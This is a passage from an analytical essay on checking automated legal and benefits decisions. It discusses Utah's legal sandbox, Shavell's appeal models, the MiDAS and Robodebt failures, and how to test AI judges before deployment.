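The sandbox had 51 authorised organisations in January 2024, but a client feedback form from the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation now lists only seven. The stricter entry rules presumably caused most of the decline. The pilot ends in 2027, when the court will decide what to do next. The court's committee on regulatory reform has been meeting since May 2025, and its February 2026 agenda included increasing the number of licensed paralegal practitioners, according to papers from the Utah Supreme Court (2026). These practitioners are licensed as individuals, so adding more of them would resemble ordinary lawyer admission more than the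 sandbox.

### Experiments on clients

Someone who takes a divorce to a business in a sandbox becomes part of an experiment, and may expect the regulator to have turned weak applicants away. By June 2024, Utah's court had not refused any applicant that the committee recommended. Utah authorised 51 of 105 applications, but the rest did not all fail a safety test, since the committee rejected some and others withdrew or were still waiting. The court's later order removed businesses for serving the wrong people, without any finding that they had harmed clients. Utah's experience therefore provides little evidence that a sandbox would detect and stop a dangerous service.

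Supporters can reply that many clients would otherwise have had no help. Utah's rules reflect this reasoning and require the office to compare the risk of a service with the options people already have. For someone who would have gone to court alone, an imperfect assistant may well be an improvement. The argument is weaker for a client who would have hired a lawyer. The court limited entry to businesses that reach underserved people, which made the comparison more favourable to the sandbox but also concentrated the experiment on people least able to recover from a mistake.

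Medical researchers also test treatments on people who need them, but they normally obtain informed consent and compare the results with another group's. Utah requires businesses to disclose their status to clients. However, the office's descriptions of the authorised businesses were suitable mainly for specialists, scoring 9.5 on a reading scale where plain English scores 60 or more. Some of the scheme's leaders worried that businesses were presenting authorisation as an endorsement from the court. The experiment also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the clients who bore its risk were better off.

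A regulator could avoid all of these faults. It could cap the number of clients at first, check a random sample of finished work, and publish in advance the error rate at which it would suspend a service. It could also require insurance of the kind Amir and colleagues propose, so that a client harmed during the trial would not have to sue a start-up with no money. These conditions would make entry more expensive and might keep some useful services off the market.

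### The UK's advisory lab

In June 2026 the UK government launched the *Advisory AI Growth Lab*, with legal services as its first sector. Legal Futures' *Legal services lead way as government's first AI Growth Lab* reports that legal businesses, technology firms and conveyancing companies, which handle property sales, could apply. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, the Legal Services Board and the regulators of licensed conveyancers and data protection are taking part.

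Utah's court suspends certain rules for the businesses it admits to its sandbox. The British lab, which the government also calls a sandbox, operates without changing existing legal or regulatory requirements, as the Legal Services Board explains. Participants must still obtain any authorisation they need, as Garfield.Law did, and can still face enforcement if they break a rule. The data protection regulator, the ICO (2026), describes the service as clear, practical information on how existing rules apply to new uses of AI.

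The Legal Services Board also describes companies testing products in real-world conditions under regulatory supervision before selling them. This sounds closer to staged permission, but it gives the regulators no new power to keep a product off the market. A company whose software gives unreserved legal advice can launch it in England without joining the lab. The lab may still help a careful company that is unsure how the rules apply, and clients keep all their legal protections when a company takes part. It seems less likely to affect a careless company, which has no reason to apply.

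A sandbox that relaxed the 2007 Act's requirements would need legislation, but the advisory lab operates without it. Applications to the lab closed on 27 September 2026, according to Bristol Law Society's *The Advisory AI Growth Lab*, so it is too early to judge its results.

### Deference to agencies that audit their AI

A proposal for American government agencies links checks on a system more directly to later court review. Judges often defer to an agency on technical questions because it has expertise they lack. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues for "deference to audit", under which deference to an agency that uses AI should depend on whether it has audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

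The agency would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitored it, and which version was in use. A court could consult this file along with the ordinary record of the decision. If an update effectively amended the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process before relying on the updated system.

This gives an agency a reason to test its software even if no law requires certification, because good evidence of testing would help it in court. Testing could also save money. One evaluation can support many decisions, so Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

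The proposal could go wrong at the imaginary heating agency, which might pass an audit in the spring and then replace its link to the population register. If lawyers looked only for changes to the AI model, the new link would not trigger a new process, even though it caused the wrongful refusals. The trigger would have to cover changes to data sources as well.

Deference to the audit could also weaken the combination of regulation and liability that the economic models support. In those models, a regulator can set a modest standard because the threat of liability leads suppliers to exceed it. If passing an audit makes a later challenge harder to win, suppliers have less reason to exceed the standard, so the audit needs to be stricter. A court could limit the problem by deferring to the audit on whether the register is generally reliable, while leaving the tribunal free to decide from the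 widow's own evidence whether she lives alone.

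## Which errors come to light when correction depends on a challenge

A tribunal hears the widow's evidence only if she appeals. Review after the fact therefore relies on one of two assumptions, both of which supporters of certification doubt. The first is that people usually notice wrong decisions and contest them, and the second is that the few who do will bring about a correction for everyone else.

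### Shavell's model of appeals

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives the main theoretical argument for relying on the losing side to challenge errors. Losers often know something that the decision-maker did not, such as who lives in their house. If people with wrong decisions appeal and people with correct ones do not, the tribunal hears only a small share of cases, and most of those need correcting. This can be a cheaper way to reduce mistakes than spending more on every first decision. The argument also explains why the law lets the loser start an appeal instead of having the tribunal choose which cases to reopen.

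The cost of appealing is supposed to separate the two groups. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, states the condition. Let *R*ₑ be what a loser can expect to gain from an appeal if the decision was wrong, *R*ₙ the expected gain if it was right, and *c* the cost of appealing. Only people with wrong decisions appeal when

*R*ₑ > *c* > *R*ₙ.

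Suppose the heating supplement is worth £300, and the tribunal reverses 80% of wrong refusals and 10% of correct ones. Before costs, a wrongly refused pensioner can expect to gain £240 from an appeal, and a correctly refused one £30. If an appeal costs £50 in time and travel, only the wrongly refused have reason to bring one. If it costs nothing, both groups have reason to appeal, and a £50 fee would again deter only the correctly refused. If it costs £400, nobody has reason to appeal unless the state pays part of the cost. A subsidy of about £250 would reduce the cost to about £150, low enough for the wrongly refused to appeal but still too high for the correctly refused.

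The argument depends on losing parties hearing about the decision in time to appeal and knowing whether it was wrong. It also depends on the tribunal being better at recognising errors than the first decision-maker.

Edward Schwartz objected that a judge in this model would learn something from the appeal itself. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, the judge could reverse every decision without reading the file. Shavell answers that judges do not reason this way, and that if they did, every loser would appeal. His answer seems right for a single case. But an agency that loses nearly all its appeals has good reason to suspect its system, and nothing in the model requires it to investigate.

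Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, adds that the threat of an appeal can improve decisions even if nobody appeals. A decision-maker who dislikes being reversed will stay close enough to the right answer that an appeal isn't worth its cost to the loser. If the right award is £300 and an appeal costs £50, the claimant won't challenge an award of at least £250. Where only the claimant can appeal, as in American Social Security cases, an award of £500 also goes unchallenged, because the claimant has no reason to complain.

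An official who wrongly deducts £50 from one award does limited damage, but software that makes the same error in 40,000 cases withholds £2 million, and none of the claimants has a financial reason to appeal over £50. A low number of appeals, like the low number of complaints in Utah's sandbox, is therefore weak evidence that the decisions are good.

Appeals may also make the first decision-maker less careful, as *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) shows in a model of criminal trials. Suppose an error does harm *h*, to which the decision-maker gives weight α. Without appeals, the decision-maker's loss from each error is α*h*. If appeals correct a share *q* of errors, and each reversal does damage *z* to the decision-maker's reputation, the average loss per error becomes (1 − *q*)α*h* + *qz*. That is less than α*h* whenever *z*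 is less than α*h*. An official who cares more about the harm than about being reversed then has less reason to avoid errors, because appeals will correct some of them. The full model also includes the effect of errors on crime, which can push the result either way. For a benefits agency, *z* may be close to zero, since a lost appeal costs it little more than the money it already owed.

### How many errors remain

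Suppose an agency makes 40,000 decisions and 5% of them, or 2,000, are wrong. If 10% of the people who received wrong decisions appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 160 decisions and leave 1,840 uncorrected. The table shows how the result changes when one figure is varied at a time.

| Change to the example | Wrong decisions | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 160 | 1,840 |
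| Only 1% of decisions are wrong | 400 | 32 | 368 |
| Only 1% of those affected appeal | 2,000 | 16 | 1,984 |
| Half of those affected appeal | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Everyone who appeals wins | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 |
| One ruling corrects 1,500 errors with the same cause | 2,000 | 1,540 | 460 |

A lower error rate reduces the number of errors but not the share left uncorrected, which is 92% in the first two rows. Improving tribunals so that the success rate rises from 80% to 100% corrects only 40 more decisions, while doubling the appeal rate to 20% corrects 160 more.

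The last row is the strongest reply supporters of review have. If three-quarters of the errors come from one fault, such as the outdated register link, a single ruling that makes the agency reopen past decisions can correct all of them. A low appeal rate then matters much less. If each of the 200 appeals had an independent 1% chance of producing such a ruling, the chance of at least one would be about 87%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many people appeal, but more about whether a successful appeal corrects anything beyond the appellant's own payment.

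### Michigan's fraud findings

In Michigan, the actual appeal rate was close to the example's, but the error rate was far higher. The state's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud among people who had claimed benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the software could take a case from first suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund without a human decision. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked.

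The software compared the wages employers reported with the weeks in which each person had drawn benefits. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, the software spread the quarter's total evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 a week throughout, including the eight weeks without work. One claimant's notice listed wages of $733.45 for every week of the quarter.

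MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. A finding of fraud in Michigan requires intent, but the software could not assess intent and instead followed branching rules supplied by the agency. Under these rules, the software found fraud if a person chose "I needed the money", even after they had answered that they had not lied on purpose. It also found fraud if they did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

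Many people never saw the questions. The agency either posted the questionnaire to an online account and sent an email that mentioned neither fraud nor eligibility, or mailed it to the last postal address on file. MiDAS searched back six years, so some of these people had long since stopped claiming benefits and had no reason to check their accounts. When letters came back as undeliverable, the system kept sending mail to the same address. After a finding, the agency sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither included the agency's reasons for thinking the person had acted intentionally.

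The person then had 30 days to appeal. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, with interest of 1% a month, and the agency could take tax refunds and part of a person's wages. Claimants were sometimes careless, and a system that treats silence as proof of fraud will punish careless people as well as dishonest ones. One of the people who sued had regularly deleted the agency's emails, though someone had opened her online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding.

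The agency later re-examined its findings, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). People had appealed 4,955 findings, about 7%, and had not appealed the other 62,784. Of the unappealed findings, the computer had decided 40,195 by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of those. It reversed 44% of the other 22,589, which it had referred to an investigator. The reviewed cases involved 49,910 people. The agency has since put the number of people it wrongly accused at about 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

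The agency reversed 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned*. Even if all 4,955 appeals concerned wrong findings, only about 10% of the wrong findings were appealed.

Accounts of MiDAS often cite a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 cases (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (Pasquale, 2021) applies it to charges against more than 40,000 people, but the completed review does not support that use of the figure.

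In most of the reversed cases, the person had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone, so these reversals also do not mean that 85% of the people owed nothing. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, presumably including some against people who had lied. The error was still serious because a person who misreported $1,000 of wages by mistake might owe $1,000, but the fraud finding could add a $4,000 penalty.

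Shavell's assumption about what losers know fits this case fairly well. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to a state auditor, only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding. If that rate applied to all 4,955 appeals, people who appealed were wrongly accused more often than people who did not, as the model predicts. But most people with a good case never appealed, and bad notices are the most likely reason in many cases. At that rate, appeals would have corrected about 4,560 findings, leaving nearly ten times as many for the later review.

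An appeal did not always stop the agency from collecting money either. Grant Bauserman protested in time when the agency demanded $19,910 in December 2014, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it accepted that he had been eligible, and it later returned the money.

Compensation took far longer. Bauserman and others sued in 2015 on behalf of everyone in their position. An appeal court dismissed the case in 2017 because it was filed too late. In 2019 the state's supreme court revived it, but only for people who had sued within six months of losing their property. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) acknowledges that this reduced the number of people eligible. The supreme court did not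 confirm until July 2022 that the state could owe damages at all.

The parties settled for $20 million that October. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payments to follow within weeks, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan counted a little over 3,000 people who would share the money, fewer than one in ten of those the agency says it wrongly accused. That comparison overstates how many victims the settlement missed, because many of the others had never paid anything and some had already received refunds. Still, an eligible person whom MiDAS accused in its first month waited more than ten years for compensation.

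### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a larger scale. Its working-age benefits depend on income in each fortnight, while the tax office held totals for longer periods. Under the Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, the welfare agency compared the two. If someone could not or did not explain a difference, the system spread the tax office's total evenly across fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year. Pasquale attributes the scheme's failure to flawed data, false assumptions about the facts and misguided ones about the law.

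In June 2021 the Federal Court of Australia said that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from about 381,000 of those people.

Some people who appealed won on grounds that applied to almost everyone. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held in several cases that an average could not prove what a person had earned in a particular fortnight. He also held that the burden of proof was on the agency, not the person. The agency accepted the results for those individuals but kept using averages for others.

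In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The agency recalculated it to zero, which left little for the court to decide. In Deanna Amato's case, the government conceded in November 2019 that it had no lawful basis for her averaged debt, and the court made a declaration to that effect. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month, 32 months after the first of Carney's decisions.

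The 2021 settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds and cancelled debts. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Why individual wins stayed individual

Carney could cancel a debt in a case before him, but he had no power to order the agency to stop averaging. The tribunal did not publish its first-level benefit decisions, so people who later received debt notices could not look up the argument that had worked. Those decisions also did not bind other tribunal members.

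The agency could have appealed the rulings against it, and a higher ruling would have settled the question, but it had little reason to. Accepting a loss meant giving up a debt of perhaps A$2,000, while losing an appeal would have put more than a billion dollars of other debts in doubt. The person who had won had no reason to appeal. An agency that considers only its budget will therefore accept defeat in the cases that matter most to everyone else.

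Shavell's 2006 article examines both settlements and appeals through several levels, and reaches more optimistic conclusions. In the model, the highest court influences even the first decision, because adjudicators at each level expect the losing side to appeal a bad ruling. That influence fails if the only party with a reason to appeal would rather not have a higher court decide the question. Shavell also finds that settlements don't make decisions worse, since an adjudicator who wants a particular outcome will avoid provoking a settlement just as much as an appeal. But the adjudicator in the model is separate from the parties. The welfare agency made the first decision and was also the opposing party, so it could settle one case and keep using its method in the rest.

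A person deciding whether to appeal has no reason to count the benefit to others. This matters for an arrangement Pasquale imagines, in which a state pays claimants an extra $20 a month if they agree to let a machine-learning program end their benefits with no appeal. Pasquale objects mainly that people should not have to trade away the right to put their case to another person. The arrangement also has an economic problem. Each claimant might reasonably value the right to appeal at less than $20 a month, since they are unlikely to need it, but if all of them accept, nobody can bring an appeal that would expose a fault affecting them all.

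### What courts and audits can do sooner

Courts did much to stop both schemes. In Michigan, a group of claimants filed *Zynda v. Arwood* in April 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings four months later. The 2017 settlement committed the agency to re-examining old findings, including the great majority that nobody had appealed. A few people who sued thus helped tens of thousands who had not, much as assumed in the last row of the table. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

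It is hard to say how much credit the lawsuit deserves. State auditors criticised the handling of returned mail in July 2015, a member of Congress and local reporters kept up the pressure, and federal inspectors reported that November that the agency's practices broke federal law. The agency had also re-examined more than 20,000 cases before the settlement. According to Government Technology, records show that officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they switched off the automatic findings.

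A class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, can make one win count for many. It works best when one fault explains every claim. In *Cahoo*, five claimants sued the contractors and officials behind MiDAS on behalf of a proposed class of about 67,000. The judge saw strong evidence that the system had denied people due process, but refused to let the case proceed as a class action because the claims differed. Some people had received confusing notices and others none. Wage averaging had harmed only some of them, and each claim might depend on whether the person had known of the accusation. A system with several faults is therefore harder to challenge collectively than a system with one, although it probably harms more people.

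The judge thought that people whose only fault was not returning a questionnaire might have formed a suitable class. But none of the five plaintiffs was fit to represent them, partly because three had gone through bankruptcy without listing the lawsuit among their assets. This problem may not be rare in collective claims against a system that has pushed people into debt.

Publishing rulings would help and would cost little. If Carney's decisions had appeared online with the names removed, a legal aid office could have sent the same ruling to every client with an averaged debt. Parliament could go further and require an agency that loses on a general point either to appeal within a fixed time or to apply the ruling to everyone. The agency could then no longer accept a loss in one case and continue the same practice in others. This would lead to more appeals, and an agency would occasionally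 have to follow a mistaken tribunal ruling until a higher court overturned it.

Random audits do not depend on anyone complaining. An auditor who picked 100 of the 62,784 unappealed Michigan findings and investigated them properly would have expected to reverse about 70. At a generous $500 a case, the audit would have cost $50,000, while FOX 17 puts the price of the system at $47 million. An audit can also find overpayments, which claimants have no reason to report. The auditor would need fresh evidence, such as weekly pay records from employers, because the agency's files contained averaged pay figures.

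Shavell is less enthusiastic about random monitoring, which, like the inspections in his restaurant example, costs money even when nothing is wrong. Monitoring also needs a severe penalty to change behaviour. If an agency saves £300 by wrongly refusing a claim and an auditor checks 2% of decisions, the penalty for each wrong refusal has to exceed £14,700 to remove the financial incentive. This calculation fits officials who decide cases one by one. With software, a fault found in a sample can be repaired for every case, if the agency is willing or a court can force it, so correcting the other 98% of decisions does not depend on the threat of a penalty.

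### Whether a prior check would have caught the faults

A lawyer who read MiDAS's branching rules before launch could have seen, without any data or live claimants, that they treated a claimant's silence as intent to defraud. The lawyer could also have compared the two notices and seen that neither explained the accusation.

Michigan did take outside advice, with mixed results. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, another ruling in the same litigation, reports that a consultant, CSG, recommended having an examiner review the system's proposed decisions and stating the accusation more clearly in the questionnaire. The agency did neither. But CSG had also recommended averaging wages when employers did not respond and claimants gave no credible figures, and it wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. The software company's contract required its letter templates to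 comply with state and federal law. Advice and contractual promises were evidently not enough, and a certifier would have needed the power to refuse approval.

A test against old decisions might have missed the averaging of quarterly wages. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, when the agency was halfway through re-examining the findings that involved staff, 72% of those it had reversed had used averaged wages. If the old files contained the same averages, they would have hidden the fault, but a tester with real weekly pay records would have found it quickly. The undelivered letters would have been harder to catch before deployment. A certifier could have asked what happened to returned mail, but would have needed a pilot to learn how many people never opened the emails.

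The Royal Commission established that Australian government lawyers had identified the main fault in 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation, but officials went ahead without changing the law. An independent certifier who received that advice and could block the launch would probably have prevented most of the unlawful debts, whereas a self-assessment by the same officials probably would not have.

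To catch these errors, certification would also have had to cover simple software. The court in *Cahoo* remarked that MiDAS was no marvel of artificial intelligence, and Robodebt's central fault came from a division calculation. A scheme that excluded rules-based software, as the EU's AI Act does, could have missed both systems.

### Data that would settle the point

An agency could measure the missing figures by drawing a random sample of, say, 1,000 unfavourable decisions a year, whether or not anyone had appealed. An independent team would decide each case again with fresh evidence. For every wrong decision, the team would record the cause and ask the person whether they had received the notice, realised the decision was wrong and appealed, and if not, why not. The Michigan review comes closest to this, but the agency was judging its own findings years later, and it did not explain in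 its announcement why so few people had appealed.

The agency would also need to publish the date somebody first won an appeal because of each recurring fault and the date it corrected that fault for everyone. If most errors had a few common causes, and the agency usually corrected them for everyone within weeks of the first successful appeal, an appeal rate of 10% would be tolerable for decisions that money can put right. If the gap was usually closer to Robodebt's 32 months, review after the fact would leave most affected people with wrong decisions long after someone had proved the fault, and a check before launch would be worth a long delay.

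## Whether tests before deployment predict later decisions

A check before launch is worth a long delay only if software that does well in the test goes on to make good decisions. Supporters of review after the fact doubt that it will, because a tester uses a limited number of cases, chosen in advance, and the software then decides other people's cases, perhaps for years. An earlier difficulty is that someone has to judge whether the software's test answers are correct.

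### What counts as a correct decision

Some of the imaginary heating agency's claims are easy to mark. If the income limit is £12,000 and a pensioner has £11,400, a refusal on grounds of income is wrong. A claim from a pensioner whose carer stays four nights a week is harder to mark, because two competent lawyers could disagree about whether she lives alone under the statute. Until a court rules, there may be no answer that both would accept.

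The agency tested its software against decisions its officers had already made, so the test measured only how often the software agreed with them. Suppose the officers were wrong in 2% of the old claims. Perfect software would appear to have a 2% error rate, while software that copied all their mistakes would appear to have none. To certify an error rate below 1%, the agency would need a more reliable set of answers than its own files.

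In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a way to test an AI judge without a set of correct answers. He argues that we should evaluate it by its output and ignore how it reasons. In his proposed contest, a program and perhaps ten human judges of average ability write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing which are the program's. If the program persuades the panel at least as often as the average human does, Volokh would accept it as a judge. He compares the program with the average judge because it would replace ordinary judges, who also make mistakes.

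Volokh chooses persuasion because experts disagree about what is correct, but each can say whether an opinion convinced them. For disputes about facts, he proposes a different test, in which contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. Whoever found the truth most often would win.

Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, objects that a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Suppose a park bans vehicles and an officer fines a father for pushing a pram. A clever opinion supporting the fine might shake a reader's confidence without making the fine right. A one-line opinion against it might be right even if it changed nobody's mind. This example is only partly a problem for Volokh, who counts readers as persuaded if they end up agreeing, even if the opinion didn't change their minds. Hasday's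 stronger objection is that people often disagree about who the experts are, so the losing side could reject the panel.

A further risk is that language models are good at writing convincing prose. The false authorities in the Québec arbitration award presumably looked convincing until someone tried to look them up. Volokh's panel would therefore have to check the citations and evidence as well as read the opinions.

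Hasday would instead use the court hierarchy to measure accuracy. A legal system already treats a higher court's decision as correct, so the more accurate judge is the one whom higher courts reverse less often. Courts would assign cases at random to human and robot judges at the same level, and human judges above them would review a random sample of their decisions. The sample has to be random because appealed cases are not representative. The US Supreme Court, for example, reviews only about 0.1% of the decisions of the federal appeals courts. Hasday would leave out cases in which the higher court overruled a precedent that the lower court had to follow, and would limit the comparison to decisions made on a written record, without live witnesses.

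This is a good way to compare judges, but it isn't a test before deployment, because the software decides real people's cases before anyone knows how accurate it is. A court could avoid that by having the software write decisions in cases that a human judge also decides. Only the human's decision would take effect, and the reviewing judges would grade both without knowing which was which.

Hasday contrasts the proposal with one by the legal scholars David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho, who would have an agency that adopts AI keep sending a random set of cases through ordinary human review and compare the results. Hasday points out that this makes the human decision the standard, so the comparison can never show that the software is better than the staff.

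Another possible standard is the average human decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used it for criminal sentences, where nobody knows the correct answer. Every model in the study stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. This is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy, because if the judges are on average a year too harsh, a program that always matches their average will also be a year too harsh.

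Hasday draws a mathematical argument for copying the majority from Condorcet's jury theorem. If nine judges each independently have a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 27%. Copying the majority therefore helps only if the judges are right more often than not and do not make the same mistakes.

### Language models as judges

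Researchers have since given language models the same cases as real judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal adapted from a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding atrocities by an allied army, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Participants read about either a remorseful or a defiant defendant, and received a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction.

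Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The full file was too long for the model, so they first had it summarise the precedent and the trial judgment. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was remorseful and precedent supported the conviction. The model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 40% of the judges, according to the journal version of *Judge AI* (2026). The defendant's character influenced the judges but had no clear effect on the model. In this respect the model resembled the 91 law students who also took part in the earlier research.

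Posner and Saran's regression estimates suggest that GPT-4o followed precedent mainly when it supported the conviction. The model upheld the conviction about 98% of the time when precedent supported doing so, and about 76% of the time when precedent pointed the other way. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so departures from them were not necessarily errors, but Posner and Saran suspect that the model leaned towards upholding convictions. A tester who had tried only precedents that supported the conviction would have found that the model followed precedent almost every time.

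In a further trial, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still had no effect on its decisions, but this small change in the instructions eliminated the strong effect of precedent.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran 2026), their follow-up, used newer models and a more ordinary dispute, which 61 federal judges had decided in a separate earlier experiment. A passenger suffered severe injuries in a car crash, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. If the court sat in Wyoming, a firm rule required it to apply the law of the state where the crash happened. If it sat in South Dakota, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the original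 experimenters took to mean the state where both parties lived.

The experiment had eight versions, which differed in the court, the place of the crash and which person seemed more sympathetic. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 25 times on each version, and it followed the law in all 200 runs. They also tried seven other models.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
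|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The judges' decisions had a pattern, even though their 52% is close to what chance would produce. They chose Nebraska law, and so full damages, 69% of the time, although it was the expected answer in only 54% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to cap the damages of a badly injured woman. They also doubt that every departure from the expected answer was an error, since South Dakota's standard arguably gives judges discretion.

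That defence does not work for Wyoming's rule. When the crash happened in Kansas and the injured passenger was the more sympathetic party, only about a third of the judges applied the cap that the rule required. That figure is rough because each version had only about eight judges. The equivalent South Dakota version also called for the cap, and 18% applied it. A program that copied the majority of those judges would have failed the experimenters' test almost every time.

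Whether GPT-5 was the better judge therefore depends partly on the job. A benefits officer has no power to ignore an income limit that seems harsh, so an agency mostly needs strict rule-following. A judge who reads a vague standard generously to avoid an injustice may be serving part of the standard's purpose. Hasday finds a similar gap in baseball, where everyone accepts that a machine calls pitches more accurately than human umpires, who are wrong about 8% of the time. Even there, umpires usually don't call a strike when a pitch only clips the edge of the official strike zone, and players expect them not to.

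### How many cases a test needs

A perfect score in 200 runs sounds like strong evidence, but its strength depends on how the tester chose the cases. Suppose software gets a share *p* of all its cases wrong, and a tester draws *n* of those cases at random. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect score, the tester sets this chance at 5%:

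(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a tester finds no errors in 300 random cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free cases. If the tester finds one error, they need about 475 cases to support the same 1% limit. A perfect result in Volokh's ten cases would rule out only error rates above 26%.

The formula does not apply to GPT-5's 200 runs, because they repeated eight versions of one dispute. Posner and Saran accept a similar criticism, saying that repeated runs are more like asking one person the same question many times than asking many people. The runs are good evidence that GPT-5 handles this dispute consistently, but weak evidence of how well it would handle a custody case.

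Even a random test can miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose pensioners with live-in carers make 1% of the agency's claims. A random test of 300 claims will include about three of theirs. If the software gets all three right, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only an error rate above 63% for that group. Suppose the software wrongly refuses half of these pensioners and makes no other mistakes. The overall error rate is then only 0.5%, and the test has a 22% chance of finding no errors. In a year with 400,000 claims, the software would wrongly refuse 2,000 pensioners with live-in carers.

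A tester can deal with this by deliberately choosing claims from the small group. A random sample would need about 30,000 claims to include 300 from carers, while a tester who looks for carers' claims needs only the 300. But the tester has to know that the group matters, and nobody at the agency would have thought to list pensioners whose sons had moved out without updating the register.

In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of how public services check AI, Yorke (2026) also oversampled small groups. The sample was 1,200 questions that MPs had put to British prime ministers, chosen so that less common topics were well represented. GPT-4o sorted the questions into 21 policy topics under eight set-ups, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples. Accuracy against human coders' labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels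 depending on the set-up. When Yorke ran one set-up five times without changing it, 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once.

These percentages probably don't carry over to benefits software, because GPT-4o is an old model and sorting questions by topic is not a legal decision, but the same thing can happen there. Two versions of the software might each be wrong in 3% of claims but refuse different people, so whether a pensioner got heating money could depend on how an engineer had laid out the instructions. A certificate that gave only the overall accuracy would be the same for both versions.

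Agreement among several versions of a system does not guarantee that an answer is right. In Yorke's experiment, all eight set-ups agreed with one another but not with the human coders on 191 questions. Leaving out disputed questions can also make a system look better than it is. When Yorke counted only the questions on which all the set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although none of its answers had changed.

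Yorke also reviewed 37 UK and EU documents on the use of AI in public services. Both the UK and the EU expect testing, but they mostly leave the choice of measures and pass marks to the organisations that supply or use the software. In one UK framework's example, a system passes if reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That threshold may be enough for a tool that sorts correspondence, but an agency that applied it to benefit refusals could approve software that got nearly one in five wrong.

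### Why a passed test may stop holding

A language model may do well on a test because its training text included the answers. Much of that text comes from the internet, so it can include published tests. Researchers call this contamination, and the public benchmarks in Bonardi and Branting's certification scheme are especially exposed to it.

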